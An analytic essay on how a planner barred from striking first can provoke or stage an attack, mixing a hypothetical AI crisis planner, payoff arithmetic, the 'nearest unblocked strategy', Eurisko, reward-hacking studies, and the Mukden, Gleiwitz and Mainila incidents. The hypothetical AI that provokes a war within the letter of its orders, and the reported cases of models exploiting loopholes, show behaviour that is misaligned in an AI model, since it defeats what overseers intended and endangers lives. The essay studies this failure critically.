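# Provoking an adversary to strike first as a way around no-first-use rules

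## What a no-first-use rule forbids and what it leaves open

A no-first-use rule bars a planner from being the first to use force, or the first to use a particular kind of weapon. A planner here is anyone or anything that chooses military and diplomatic moves toward a set objective, such as a head of government, a general staff, or an AI system. The best-known no-first-use rules are the nuclear pledges of China and India, but a government could put the same limit on any weapon and any planner. Such a rule usually leaves a planner free to take steps that get the other side to strike first, and a planner that would gain from a war may find that those steps are its best remaining options.

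Suppose a government puts an AI system in charge of a dispute over a mountain valley, with orders to settle it on favorable terms and never to fire first. The system may post troops anywhere on its own side of the line, schedule exercises, issue statements and write to the other government. It estimates that talks would win half the valley and a short war would win all of it. It interprets its orders as allowing that war once the other side has opened fire. So it sends patrols a little closer to the opposing post each night, holds an artillery exercise within earshot, leaves two letters unanswered, and waits for a tired sentry to shoot. When he does, the system can go to war without having broken its orders. The officials who wrote them presumably wanted to avoid a war, or at least to avoid causing one, but they didn't include that in the orders.

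### The nuclear pledges

China's current white paper on the subject, the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), commits the country to no first use of nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances". It also promises unconditionally not to use or threaten to use them against states without nuclear weapons or against nuclear-weapon-free zones. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) ranked the white paper as the most definitive Chinese statement on nuclear weapons in some 20 years. CGTN (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported that China also wants the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty to exchange no-first-use commitments.

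China's no-first-use pledge restricts using nuclear weapons but not preparing to use them. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) notes that China restated the pledge while US intelligence was alleging that intercontinental missiles were already in a third of the silos at China's new missile bases. Even if the allegation is true, loading the silos did not break the pledge. The white paper also criticizes provocation, objecting to "inciting confrontation and creating crises" and accusing "a certain country" of provoking tension by deploying missiles in the Asia-Pacific. But that complaint is separate from the pledge, whose terms do not depend on who created the crisis.

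India declared its no-first-use policy after its nuclear tests of May 1998 and made it official doctrine in January 2003 (Carnegie Endowment, 2014). The short text that the Prime Minister's Office (2003) published has more conditions than China's. India will use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack "on Indian territory or on Indian forces anywhere", and the retaliation will be "massive and designed to inflict unacceptable damage". The one exception is that India keeps the option of nuclear retaliation for a major biological or chemical attack, in which case it could be the first to use a nuclear weapon.

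The word "anywhere" extends the trigger to nuclear attacks on Indian forces outside India. If an Indian column crossed a border and the defender used a small nuclear weapon against it on the defender's own soil, that would count as the triggering attack under this wording. Where India sends its troops therefore affects what can set off the retaliation, and the published doctrine does not limit where they can go.

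Still, provocation is a poor way around a nuclear pledge, because the attack that would lift the ban is a nuclear strike on one's own side. Provocation makes sense only where the first blow would do little damage. India's chemical and biological exception comes somewhat nearer to that, and a general rule about force comes much nearer. China also has a general principle. The same white paper bases the country's defence policy on "striking only after being attacked", with no mention of nuclear weapons. On its face, a burst of rifle fire could satisfy that principle. The orders in the valley case are general in the same way.

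### What the rule has to define

An order never to fire first has to define what counts as firing. Artillery fire counts, but it is less clear whether jamming a radar, ramming a patrol boat, cutting a power cable or shooting down a drone does. A planner that wants a war can do anything that falls just short of the definition. A broader definition would forbid more of these acts, but if it applies to both sides, it also means that a smaller act by the adversary frees the planner to fire. If downing a drone counts as an attack, for example, the planner may not down drones, but it can fly its own where the adversary is sure to down them. Nuclear pledges mostly avoid this problem because a nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else, although even the Indian text leaves someone to judge whether a chemical attack was "major".

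The rule also needs a way to decide who acted first. After a night-time exchange of fire at a border post, each side will usually report that the other began it. Someone has to decide whose records count, and if the evidence comes from the planner's own sensors and logs, the planner is judging its own case. They also have to decide how far back to look, since a shot fired on Tuesday may be a response to an incursion the day before. Finally, they have to decide whose shots count, because a rule that binds only the planner's own forces leaves a friendly militia free to fire.

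Honest error can corrupt the record too. According to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* (2026), on November 9, 1979, a recorded missile-attack scenario went out by mistake beyond the headquarters of North American Aerospace Defense Command, and American air-defence aircraft took off in response. Built-in checks exposed the error in under six minutes. A planner that meant to keep its no-first-use rule would have depended on those checks as much as one that did not.

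The last thing to settle is how much force a planner may use once the other side has attacked. It might be allowed only to fire on the gun that fired, to do whatever is needed to push the attacker back over the line, or to fight a war for the whole valley. India's doctrine promises a massive response because the threat deters. But if a planner is seeking an attack, a larger permitted response gives it more to gain. The valley orders don't specify the permitted response, so the system supplies its own interpretation, and a broad one suits its objective. The orders also don't specify when the permission ends.

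### The nearest unblocked strategy

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, call this pattern the "nearest unblocked strategy". The entry of that name in Arbital, an online reference work on the subject, describes a system that judges X to be the best thing to do. Its designers add a penalty P that they believe excludes everything bad about X. The system may then choose X′, the option most like X that does not trigger P.

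The article's main example is an AI meant to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it grows more capable, it considers giving people heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for that. It turns to cocaine, and they penalise every drug on the schedule of prohibited substances. It starts to research a new drug that isn't on the schedule. They penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone, and it plans to build a separate machine to do it. They extend the penalty to machines, and it plans to pay humans to administer heroin. They broaden the penalty again, and it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. After one more patch, it goes back to helping with the garbage, and everyone relaxes. Then it becomes too capable for the programmers to edit and finds that it could alter human brains to produce the opiates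 themselves.

In the article's notation, the system's preferences on round i are U_i and the best option it can reach is X_i. The programmers add a penalty P_i, which gives new preferences U_(i+1). Behaviour then looks acceptable until the range of available options widens and the system settles on X_(i+1), which differs from X_i by the least change that escapes P_i. Good behaviour after a patch is therefore weak evidence that the patch worked, since the system may not have come across the next option yet. A planner that behaves well in exercises against a scripted opponent may be in this position, because a scripted opponent cannot be frightened into striking first.

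The advertising campaign is the step closest to provocation. In the earlier steps the AI drugs people itself or has a machine or a hired hand do it, but in the campaign it persuades people to drug themselves. It gets its result through someone else's choice, as the valley planner does with the sentry. The programmers' answer, a penalty on persuading humans to use drugs, corresponds to a rule against causing the adversary to attack. Whether anyone can write such a rule for a military planner is a much harder question than the happiness story suggests.

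According to the article, the difficulty should recur when three conditions hold. First, the system searches for options by their results, so when one is blocked it can still find others with the same result. Second, there are too many possible actions for anyone to list every one close to the forbidden act. In tic-tac-toe a designer can forbid the centre square and check whether any other square works almost as well, but no such check is possible in the real world. Third, the designers cannot specify exactly what they value, whereas in chess the rules define a win. A crisis planner ordered to obtain "good terms" meets all three conditions. The article reports no experiment and relies on argument and a loose parallel with people who keep the letter of a new law but carry on much as before.

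A commenter named Paul replied under the article that nobody sensible would build a system to maximise something minus an improvised penalty, because the design looks doomed from the start. He may well be right about AI research, but this is less reassuring about armies, which commonly give orders as an objective plus a list of prohibitions. Fakti.bg's *САЩ ще използват AI за насочване при атаки с дронове и ракети*, a Bulgarian summary of a Business Insider interview from October 2026, describes planned military software with the same structure. Brigadier General Carpenter, who heads the US Army's multidomain command in Europe, expects it to compare sensor data with the commander's aims and limits, then propose options ranging from a conventional strike to a cyber operation.

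Arbital recommends letting the system choose only from a list of approved acts, instead of listing forbidden ones. This helps less than one would hope with a military planner, because any usable list would include patrols, exercises and reinforcements, which are what the valley planner used.

### Three routes to a permitted war

A planner that wants to fight, and may not begin, has broadly three ways to go about it:

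- In a staged attack, one side carries out or invents an incident and blames it on the other, as Japanese officers did at Mukden in 1931 and the SS did at Gleiwitz in 1939.
- In provocation, the planner makes moves short of the forbidden force in order to get the adversary to attack, and the attack that follows is real.
- In making an attack imminent, the planner drives the adversary to the brink of striking and then fires first itself, under an exception that allows a state to forestall an attack.

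### How far armed forces use AI to plan

The valley system is imaginary, and no official statement from 2026 describes a system with as much authority. The most widely deployed planning aid in the Western alliance is probably the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *Joint Warfare Centre Advances AI in NATO Training and Exercises* (2026) introduced it in January as the alliance's first AI-enabled command and control platform. By May, according to the same centre's *Exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026 concludes* (2026), every headquarters in Allied Command Operations, the part of NATO that runs its military operations, was using it to follow events and support its "decision cycle". Libertad Digital's *La OTAN pone a prueba sus planes de defensa* (2026) reported that it helped headquarters exchange information and build a shared operating picture in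 the autumn exercise Steadfast Duel. But Colonel Arnel David, who runs the rollout, complained in Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* on November 30 that many of his peers would rather stick with PowerPoint.

A provocation would first appear when a staff drafts courses of action, the alternative ways of carrying out a mission. AI tools for this work are newer than those for building a shared picture of the battlefield. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes COA-GPT, an experimental US system that generates and compares courses of action and aims to cut planning from hours or days to seconds. The Army tested it in July at Fort Irwin, California. In October the US III Armored Corps tested AI tools in a planning exercise with British and Polish partners, according to an Army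 statement summarised by Eurasia Review. The French Army has its own language model for staff officers, called Berthier after Napoleon's chief of staff (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*).

Colonel Ryan Bell, who commands a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, told Breaking Defense that language models do not really understand three-dimensional space and so are not good at developing courses of action (*Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*, 2026). His objection is serious for a task like moving a company over a ridge, but it applies less to the valley planner's methods, since timing an exercise or leaving a letter unanswered requires little understanding of terrain.

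All of these systems advise, proposing moves for a person to order rather than giving the orders themselves. US Army officials stress this difference. The laboratory's programme manager for COA-GPT said the Army was not replacing soldiers with AI, and *LANPAC 2026* (Lacdan, 2026), an Army news story, describes the service's new command network as a way to enhance a leader's decisions without replacing them. But Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, head of Army Cyber Command, said in October that the command is gradually widening what its AI agents may do alone, although a human still checks all their work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026).

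Keeping a person in charge protects less against provocation than against a machine that opens fire. The retired Air Force general David Deptula told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, and AI that controls it. He said the standard should be human judgment over the use of force. Carpenter likewise gives the human the final say over the choice of a lawful target. A patrol, an exercise or a stiff letter is not a use of force, so a safeguard at that point does not apply to it. An officer may review those moves anyway. But unless someone has required the system to show its forecast, an officer who picks a patrol route from a list of options will not learn that the system ranked it first because it was likely to draw fire.

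## How a ban on striking first can make provocation the best plan

Invented numbers can illustrate the valley planner's choice. Suppose striking first is worth 100 to the planner and the status quo is worth 30. Fighting after the other side has attacked is worth 80, less than striking first, because the planner has to absorb the first blow. If the planner waits, the attack probability (the chance that the adversary strikes first) is 0.02. Provocation raises this probability to 0.40, but the planner loses 5 through spent fuel, tired troops and soured talks.

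| Plan | Sum | Value to the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Strike first | none needed | 100 |
| Wait | 0.02 × 80 + 0.98 × 30 | 31 |
| Provoke | 0.40 × 80 + 0.60 × 30 − 5 | 45 |

The planner strikes first if no rule forbids it. If a rule does, the best remaining plan is to provoke the adversary into striking first. The rule still helps, because it lowers the chance of war from 100% to 40%, but the officials who wrote it presumably hoped for a chance closer to 2%.

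### The condition for provocation

Write p₀ for the attack probability if the planner waits and p₁ for the attack probability if it provokes. Let W be the value of fighting after an attack, Q the value of the status quo, and c the cost of provoking. Waiting is then worth Q + p₀(W − Q), and provoking is worth Q + p₁(W − Q) − c. Provoking is better when

(p₁ − p₀) × (W − Q) > c

The rise in attack probability multiplied by the gain from war over the status quo must exceed the cost. Here, the product is 0.38 × 50 = 19, and the cost is 5.

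With a margin that wide, the planner doesn't need good forecasts. If provocation lowers the planner's payoff by 5, it breaks even by raising the attack probability by only 0.10. Leaving a letter unanswered might lower the payoff by 1, and then a rise of 0.02 is enough, which is small enough that an officer reviewing the plan could easily miss it. The planner may also get more than one try. If a failed provocation changes nothing, the option of a second attempt raises the value of provoking from 45 to 54, and unlimited attempts raise it to 67.5 and make war close to certain again. Assuming that failure changes nothing is generous to the planner, though, because sentries may get used to the patrols or their government may pull the post back.

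The condition does not include the value of striking first, so a heavier penalty on the planner's own first strike does not affect the choice between provoking and waiting. If the officials subtract a penalty for striking first instead of forbidding it, the planner still strikes first at a penalty of 50. Above 55 it switches to provocation, and raising the penalty to a million changes nothing further. If provocation were impossible, preventing the first strike would take a penalty above 69. A lower penalty seems to work when provocation is possible because the planner can provoke instead.

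The incentive to provoke depends on W, the value to the planner of a war that the other side starts. If W is 30, the same as peace, provoking is worth 25 and waiting is worth 30, so the planner does better to wait. The incentive already disappears once W falls to about 43, because provoking itself takes 5 off the planner's payoff. Under a nuclear pledge, W would be far below 30. Caps on the permitted response would lower W, and limits on causal influence would keep p₁ − p₀ small, but both raise difficulties.

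The planner can settle on provocation without hating the adversary or deceiving anyone. Its sums would be the same if it published every patrol route and showed its superiors its forecasts. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a review of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, notes that a system that reward hacks, meaning it finds an unintended way to score well, is often optimising its objective exactly as its designers specified it. The review distinguishes flaws in the scoring from gaps in the constraints, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy. A flaw in the scoring generally calls for a change in what the system gets credit for. The valley orders have that kind of flaw, because they give full credit for a war that the officials did not want, and further prohibitions would not remove that credit.

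### Eurisko and the fleet rules

Eurisko, a computer program that Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford University, helped to win a wargame tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, after the rules had changed. In the game, Trillion Credit Squadron, each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on a futuristic fleet, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Eurisko simulated battles between designs, compared the winner with the loser, and turned the differences into new rules of thumb. It ran about 10,000 battles before the first tournament, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984).

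Most entrants brought about 20 ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. The fleet also included a tiny ship so agile that no ordinary opponent could hit it. Lenat explained in *EURISKO* that a losing fleet could leave that ship in the line while the others withdrew for repairs, and then in effect start the battle again. Lenat's last opponent did a few calculations and surrendered. Another design exploited the rule that a hit on the crew cuts it to the next lower power of ten. The ship needed 99 people and carried 101, so the first hit still left enough crew to run it.

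The organisers banned repairs, changed other rules, and announced the final version only about a week before the 1982 tournament. Eurisko's more general rules of thumb still applied, and it won with a fleet made up mostly of fast ships with no armour.

*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes one of the changes. Each fleet had to hold back part of its tonnage as fuel tenders. Lenat's side used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. The directors responded by making the swap slower. Lenat wrote that the new rules introduced more loopholes than they eliminated. One new trick was a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility.

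That passage circulates on AI safety forums as a real example of an AI finding nearby unblocked strategies several times. The quotation is accurate, but Lenat's own papers support a more modest claim. The rules were revised only once between the two wins, although that revision closed several loopholes. Lenat wrote that the heuristic behind the fuel-tender trick "caused us to consider" it, so a person was involved in the idea. He also gave himself 60% of the credit for winning and Eurisko 40%, since he went through its output after every 12 hours or so of machine time and threw out rules he thought were bad. The second fleet was hardly the nearest alternative to the first, because it had no armour and the first was heavily armoured. Eurisko is good evidence that new rules open new loopholes, but weaker evidence that the next exploit will resemble the last.

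Human players were looking for loopholes too. In *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, a draft among Lenat's files, Housman (1982) complained that designers bought single batteries of weapons only to exploit the rule on how damage accumulates. Many players were also using robot pilots to get around the limit on pilots, so he proposed making the no-robots rule more specific.

Lenat never released the source code, and some readers have doubted how much the program contributed. The opening post of the forum discussion *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win* suggests that the game was simply vulnerable to anyone who simulated enough battles. That may well be right, but it would make the case more worrying for anyone writing rules, because fairly ordinary search would have been enough. The program itself was real. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame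 reported finding the code in a Stanford archive in 2023, and another programmer has since run it almost unchanged.

The organisers finally asked Lenat not to come back. He told Johnson that they had threatened to end the tournament if he entered and won in 1983.

### Learning from patches

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gives a reason to expect a forbidden behaviour to have close substitutes. A system tried the behaviour because it scored well, so similar behaviour probably scores well too. In the payoff model, the war worth 80 is nearly the same as the war worth 100.

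In Armstrong's example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase and, once its owners forbid that, breaks a blue one. He suggests that the robot should treat the prohibitions as evidence of what general behaviour they are meant to rule out. The robot has to generalise to some extent anyway, since even the first prohibition requires it to recognise white vases in any light. He hopes that, with enough prohibitions, a system might infer quite different ones, such as a ban on imprisoning small children. He leaves open whether anyone can supply enough examples, and whether the system would learn to manipulate the human instead.

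Suppose officials tell a military planner not to fire first, not to have a militia fire for it, and not to fake an attack. It could infer from these examples that it must not cause a war, or only that its own side must not be behind the first shot. Both rules fit the examples equally well, but the second leaves provocation open. The officials could add an example about provocation only if they had thought of it, and they would still have to explain which patrols count as provocation.

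Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated sets of rules, 32 of them based on real regulations without their later amendments, and trained a language model to score well under each. Without being told to look for loopholes, the model rediscovered those behind 61% of the historical amendments. Each time it found a loophole, the experimenters' software added a patch to its instructions. In longer runs, its later plans often kept the old trick but sounded more compliant with the patch's wording. Multiplying the penalties by up to 20 delayed the first discovery but had little effect on the total number of loopholes found.

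This counts against relying on a list of patches, but it doesn't test Armstrong's proposal, because the training rewarded high scores and never rewarded working out what a patch was for. The institutions were also simulated, and another language model judged the results, so Liu and colleagues present their findings as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of real-world damage.

Patches can work in a small enough setting. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), measures such as restricting access to files and protecting the scoring cut the rate at which AI agents exploited their tasks from 6.5% to 0.8%, with no measurable loss of successful work. But the designers controlled that environment, while a crisis planner's side can't control the foreign army it faces.

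### Trained models are not pure optimisers

The payoff model assumes a planner that compares its options and takes the best one, but real AI models are less consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, point out that a language model has to be trained to act as an optimiser. They divided models' errors into bias, which is consistent across attempts, and variance, which is not. Variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned or acted. They expect failures on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most models did not fully apply their abilities to the goal of a task, especially when they had to gather information. On this view, an AI planner might start a war by mistake but would be unlikely to bring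 one about deliberately over several weeks.

This is a serious objection to the scenario in which a machine patiently tries to provoke a tired sentry. But Hägele and colleagues believe the objectives in their tasks had no meaningful flaws. They worry that when an objective is badly specified, the resulting error would come to dominate as models improve and their other errors shrink. That concern applies to the valley planner, whose orders are badly specified.

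Models also exploit bad specifications in direct tests. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave leading models eight kinds of task in which an unintended action would score well. In one, a sales agent could reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale. Every model took the unintended action at least some of the time in most of the settings, Grok 4 most often and the Claude models least. In four pairs of open models, the version given reinforcement learning for reasoning exploited its tasks 32% to 170% more often than the earlier version. Explicit instructions not to exploit particular features reduced the behaviour substantially but didn't end it. More training may not help either. In the simple text-based worlds of *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), the problem remained after reinforcement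 learning because models settled on a rewarding strategy before they found the safe one. None of these tasks included an adversary to provoke, so the results don't show what AI players do in a simulated crisis.

Provocation can be a problem even if the planner isn't very consistent. If it picks the higher-scoring option only 70% of the time and otherwise waits, the numbers above still give an attack probability of about 0.29, roughly 14 times what it would be if the planner always waited.

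Planning on paper also allows repeated attempts. In a test on science questions, Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers from a model reduced the variance but not the bias. They considered averaging impractical for actions in the world, which usually can't be undone. But a staff with a tool such as COA-GPT could ask it the same question fifty times before anyone moves a patrol. Combining the answers could produce a fairly stable ranking, with provocation at the top, even if the model is erratic on any single attempt.

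## Staged attacks: Mukden, Gleiwitz and the false record of who fired first

A planner that provokes an adversary still depends on the adversary to shoot. In the valley case, the sentry may hold his fire for weeks, or his government may pull him back. A staged attack gives the planner a pretext without depending on the adversary. A no-first-use rule lets the planner fight only after someone finds that an attack has happened, and that person relies on reports, wreckage and witnesses, which the planner may be able to falsify.

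A successful staged attack is also worth more to the planner than a successful provocation. In the valley figures, absorbing a real first blow cut the value of a war from 100 to 80, but a fake attack does hardly any damage, so the war that follows is worth close to 100. Success depends on how well the incident is checked, not on the adversary's temper. If exposure would leave the planner with nothing, staging beats waiting (worth 31) when the chance of fooling whoever applies the rule is above 31%, and it beats provocation (worth 45) when that chance is above 45%.

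### Why governments want a pretext

A pretext is a stated reason for using force that is not the real reason. Scholars usually treat a crisis as brinkmanship, in which each side threatens war to make the other back down. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argued that some crises are instead a "justification of hostility", in which a government that has already decided on war uses the crisis to find an excuse and shift the blame. Gurantz (2024), in *Pretexts for War and the Preinvasion Crisis in Ukraine*, a monograph for the US Army War College, accepts the idea but thinks Lebow exaggerated by making this a separate type of crisis, since governments look for justification in nearly every crisis. That seems right, and it fits the valley planner, which has no prior commitment to war but finds that war scores better.

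A pretext can be aimed at the public at home, a legislature, allies, neutral states, or even the enemy's own soldiers. Dictatorships want pretexts too, because controlling the newspapers at home does not persuade anyone abroad. An attack makes war seem urgent in a way that the real reasons, often a mixture of long-term calculations and guesses, rarely do.

Gurantz reports two explanations for why one incident, which might be fake, could change the minds of so many reasonable people. Michael Colaresi argues that people reasonably give their government the benefit of the doubt in an emergency, because the stakes may be high and they can punish a lie later. The incident may also coordinate opinion, since someone who would back a war only if others did can now expect that others will. If so, an incident can win support even from people who privately doubt the story.

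The evidence that leaders want pretexts is stronger than the evidence that pretexts change the outcome. Opinion studies do find more support for force when its purpose is to restrain an aggressor. Governments have also sacrificed a great deal to avoid looking like the aggressor. In 1973, Israel decided against a pre-emptive strike although it knew that an Egyptian attack was imminent. But Gurantz concedes that leaders can be wrong about what they need.

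Governments tend to try easier methods before staging an attack. A government will exaggerate an incident if it has one, as Lyndon Johnson did with reports of an attack in the Gulf of Tonkin that may never have happened. If it has none, it may provoke one, and if that fails, it may fake one. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff under John F. Kennedy considered assassinations, bombings and hijackings as pretexts for invading Cuba, and Russia tried to stage incidents before it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

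### Mukden, 18 September 1931

In 1931 Japan ran the South Manchuria Railway in northeastern China and kept about 10,000 soldiers there, mostly in the Kwantung Army. Foreign Minister Shidehara wanted good relations with China. A group of officers wanted to seize Manchuria and set up a state under Japanese control, but their government was an obstacle. The International Military Tribunal for the Far East (IMTFE), the Allied court that tried Japan's wartime leaders, reconstructed their actions in *Japanese Aggression Against China*, a chapter of its judgment.

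Kwantung officers had tried something similar in 1928, when they killed Zhang Zuolin, the ruler of Manchuria, by blowing up his train. They meant to exploit the confusion by calling out the whole army, but a staff officer who apparently didn't know the real purpose blocked the order. Nobody faced a court-martial, and the cabinet that had wanted one fell the next year.

The 1931 plotters prepared their response to the staged attack in advance. On 10 September they secretly installed heavy guns in an infantry compound in Mukden, now Shenyang. On 14 September the Japanese army began night exercises, with rifle and machine-gun fire, close to the barracks of the Chinese 7th Brigade. Zhang Xueliang, who had succeeded his father, confined the brigade's 10,000 men to barracks to avoid a clash. The noise did not bring the garrison out, as the officers may have hoped it would.

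The plotters were not very discreet. Kawakami, a company commander in the mining town of Fushun, asked the local police and civilians what they would do if an event in Mukden on 18 September took his company away. He also asked railway officials to arrange trains. Shidehara heard the rumours and complained to the war minister, Minami, who sent General Tatekawa to stop the plot. But Tatekawa was the plot's leader on the General Staff in Tokyo. He reached Mukden at one in the afternoon on the 18th and dined at an inn with Colonel Itagaki, the principal plotter in Manchuria. He later told a friend that he had listened to the firing with geisha and then slept soundly.

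The explosion, at about 10 p.m., broke part of one rail, but the train due in Mukden at 10:30 passed over the gap and arrived on time. A Japanese patrol reported that it had come under fire there. At 11:30 Japanese troops attacked the brightly lit barracks with artillery, and another regiment attacked the walled city. By 7:30 the next morning they held the arsenal and the airfield. Japanese forces along some 400 miles of railway had gone into action at almost the same time.

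The Chinese did almost nothing to justify any of this. When the news reached Zhang in Beijing, he told his troops to return their arms to the depot and not to retaliate, according to Nish's *Lytton Commission in Manchuria, 1931–1932*. Japan's own consul-general telephoned Itagaki repeatedly to pass on Chinese offers of a peaceful settlement. When a member of the consul's staff pressed the point in person, one of Itagaki's officers drew his sword.

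Meanwhile the false account travelled up the chain of command. General Honjo, who commanded the Kwantung Army, learned of the fighting from a newspaper agency at about 11 p.m. According to evidence at the trial, a telegram reached his headquarters shortly after midnight, reporting that the Chinese were bringing up reinforcements. The judges were not certain the telegram existed, but if it did, its report was false, because the Chinese were in full retreat. Honjo's staff urged him to use all of Japan's military strength, and he agreed. In the morning Minami told the Cabinet that Chinese troops had fired first and that the army had responded in "righteous self-defense".

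The Cabinet resolved to keep the incident from expanding. Prime Minister Wakatsuki recalled that Minami showed him maps every day with a line the army would not cross, and that the army ignored the line almost every day. On 21 September a brigade from Korea entered Manchuria without the emperor's permission, although regulations required it. The next day the Cabinet agreed to pay for the move.

Faking an attack did not get the officers permission for a war. Their government heard the self-defence story and still told them to stop. The story probably helped them more modestly, by shifting the argument in Tokyo to how far the troops should go while they kept advancing.

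### The Lytton Commission

China appealed to the League of Nations, which sent a commission of inquiry under the British Earl of Lytton. By the time it reached China in April 1932, the Japanese army had already set up the puppet state of Manchukuo. In their report that autumn, the commissioners accepted that there had been an explosion but did not say who had set the charge. They judged the damage too slight to justify military action and concluded that the Japanese operations that night were not legitimate self-defence, though they allowed that the officers on the spot might have believed they were defending themselves.

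Japan's government replied that only those officers could judge whether they had acted in self-defence. It also said the operation was fast because any army so badly outnumbered would have had an emergency plan ready. That is a fair point, so a fast response is weak evidence of staging. The IMTFE had stronger evidence, because Kawakami had named the date in advance. The defence maintained that he had guessed the day the Chinese would attack, but the judges rejected this without hesitation.

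Their judgment came in 1948, seventeen years after the explosion. The League had acted sooner but with less effect. It refused to recognise Manchukuo, and its Assembly adopted a critical report on 24 February 1933. In *Address delivered by Yosuke Matsuoka, Chief Japanese Delegate*, Matsuoka (1933) told the Assembly that Japan could not accept the report, and Japan gave notice the following month that it would leave the League. The League never imposed sanctions, and Japan held Manchuria until 1945. A catalogue summary at the Library of Congress still attributes the explosions to "anti-Japanese activists".

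### Gleiwitz, 31 August 1939

On the evening before Germany invaded Poland, the radio transmitter at Gleiwitz, a German town near the border, interrupted its programme with an appeal, partly in Polish, announcing that the station was in Polish hands. The German press reported a raid by Polish insurgents.

Nine days earlier, Hitler had told his senior commanders that he would provide a propaganda reason for starting the war, plausible or not, because nobody asks the victor afterwards whether he told the truth. The historian Jürgen Runzheimer points out in *Der Überfall auf den Sender Gleiwitz im Jahre 1939*, a study of the raid, that these remarks show Hitler intended to use a pretext, but not that he meant Gleiwitz.

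The other evidence came out mainly at the Nuremberg trials. Erwin von Lahousen, of German military intelligence, testified that in mid-August his service had to supply Polish uniforms and equipment for Operation Himmler. Two diaries from the time support his account of the uniforms, and one puts the number at 150. But Lahousen had no direct knowledge of Gleiwitz. He and his colleagues had inferred the connection, and after the surrender he asked an SS man in a military hospital what had happened.

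Only Alfred Naujocks claimed to have been at the attack on the Gleiwitz radio station. In an affidavit of 20 November 1945, he swore that Reinhard Heydrich, head of the SS security service, had ordered him to fake the attack with a handful of men and had told him that the foreign press would need proof of Polish attacks. He said his team received a code word, took the station, broadcast a speech of three or four minutes, fired some pistol shots and left. He also said that the Gestapo had delivered an unconscious man in civilian clothes, and that he had the man laid at the station entrance.

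Runzheimer did not believe that last detail. Floodlights lit the grounds from dusk, and the entrance opened onto the pavement of a main street beside staff housing, where anyone might have found the body too early. So he looked for other witnesses. His best source was a 1949 account by a former head of the station, based on what the staff had told him. In it, five men in civilian clothes walked in shortly before 8 p.m., tied up the staff and the guard, and beat them when they refused to explain the equipment. Eventually the raiders found a microphone kept for thunderstorm announcements.

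The staff's account confirms the raid but does not show who sent the raiders. The evidence that Heydrich ordered it, and for who carried it out, is mainly Naujocks's word, although Hitler's remarks make his account easier to believe. The Polish uniforms probably belong to a different incident, staged at Hohenlinde on the border. At Gleiwitz they would have made the cover story less believable, since Polish soldiers would have had to pass a fortified frontier, several towns and a police force on alert.

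Later writers have often combined the two. Gurantz writes that the SS dressed a prisoner in a Polish uniform and showed his body to journalists. In *How to Start a War* (2016), a study of eight cases, Maddox writes that Naujocks's whole team wore Polish uniforms. Naujocks made neither claim about Gleiwitz, and Runzheimer found that the authorities had never released the dead man's name or a photograph of him.

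German leaders barely used the Gleiwitz raid. Hitler spoke of fourteen border incidents in his speech of 1 September but did not mention Gleiwitz. Göring, after some hesitation, cited the raid to a Swedish intermediary. Runzheimer concluded that it neither started the war nor convinced any foreign power.

### Mainila, 26 November 1939

The Soviet Union made a similar claim three months later. It had a non-aggression pact with Finland, so this case comes closest to involving a formal no-first-use rule. Soviet radio reported that Finnish artillery had killed four Soviet soldiers at the border village of Mainila. The Soviet government demanded an apology, used Finland's refusal as grounds for dropping the pact, and invaded four days after the reported shelling.

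The British War Cabinet was sceptical at once. According to Maddox, it noted that Finland denied having any artillery within 20 kilometres of the frontier. It also thought somebody had probably foreseen the incident, because the shells had supposedly landed at 3:45 p.m. and Moscow had a formal protest ready by 8:30 that evening. The League of Nations blamed the Soviet Union and expelled it, but the war continued.

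### What the stagings needed

Each plot needed a few people who knew the attack was staged and many who didn't. Naujocks put the number who knew at Gleiwitz at six or seven. More people knew about the Mukden plot, and word of it reached the consulate, the foreign minister and the palace, but this didn't stop it because the man sent to investigate was one of the plotters. The thousands of soldiers who then took Manchuria needed only a report of an attack and a plan for responding to it.

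Those who staged the attacks also controlled the sites. The Japanese army held the damaged track, German police held the transmitter, and Mainila was on Soviet soil. Outsiders who doubted the story could not inspect the evidence until it was too late to matter.

In an older case, from 1697, several men attacked an Englishwoman and her three children in Virginia, and colonists blamed the neighbouring Piscataway. Governor Nicholson ordered an investigation instead of a reprisal. It pointed to the Iroquois, who had allegedly paid for the attack to start a war between the Piscataway and the English. This account calls for some caution because Maddox takes it from court records in which the first admissions came under threat of hanging. Nicholson had not staged the attack himself and was willing to wait, and no war followed.

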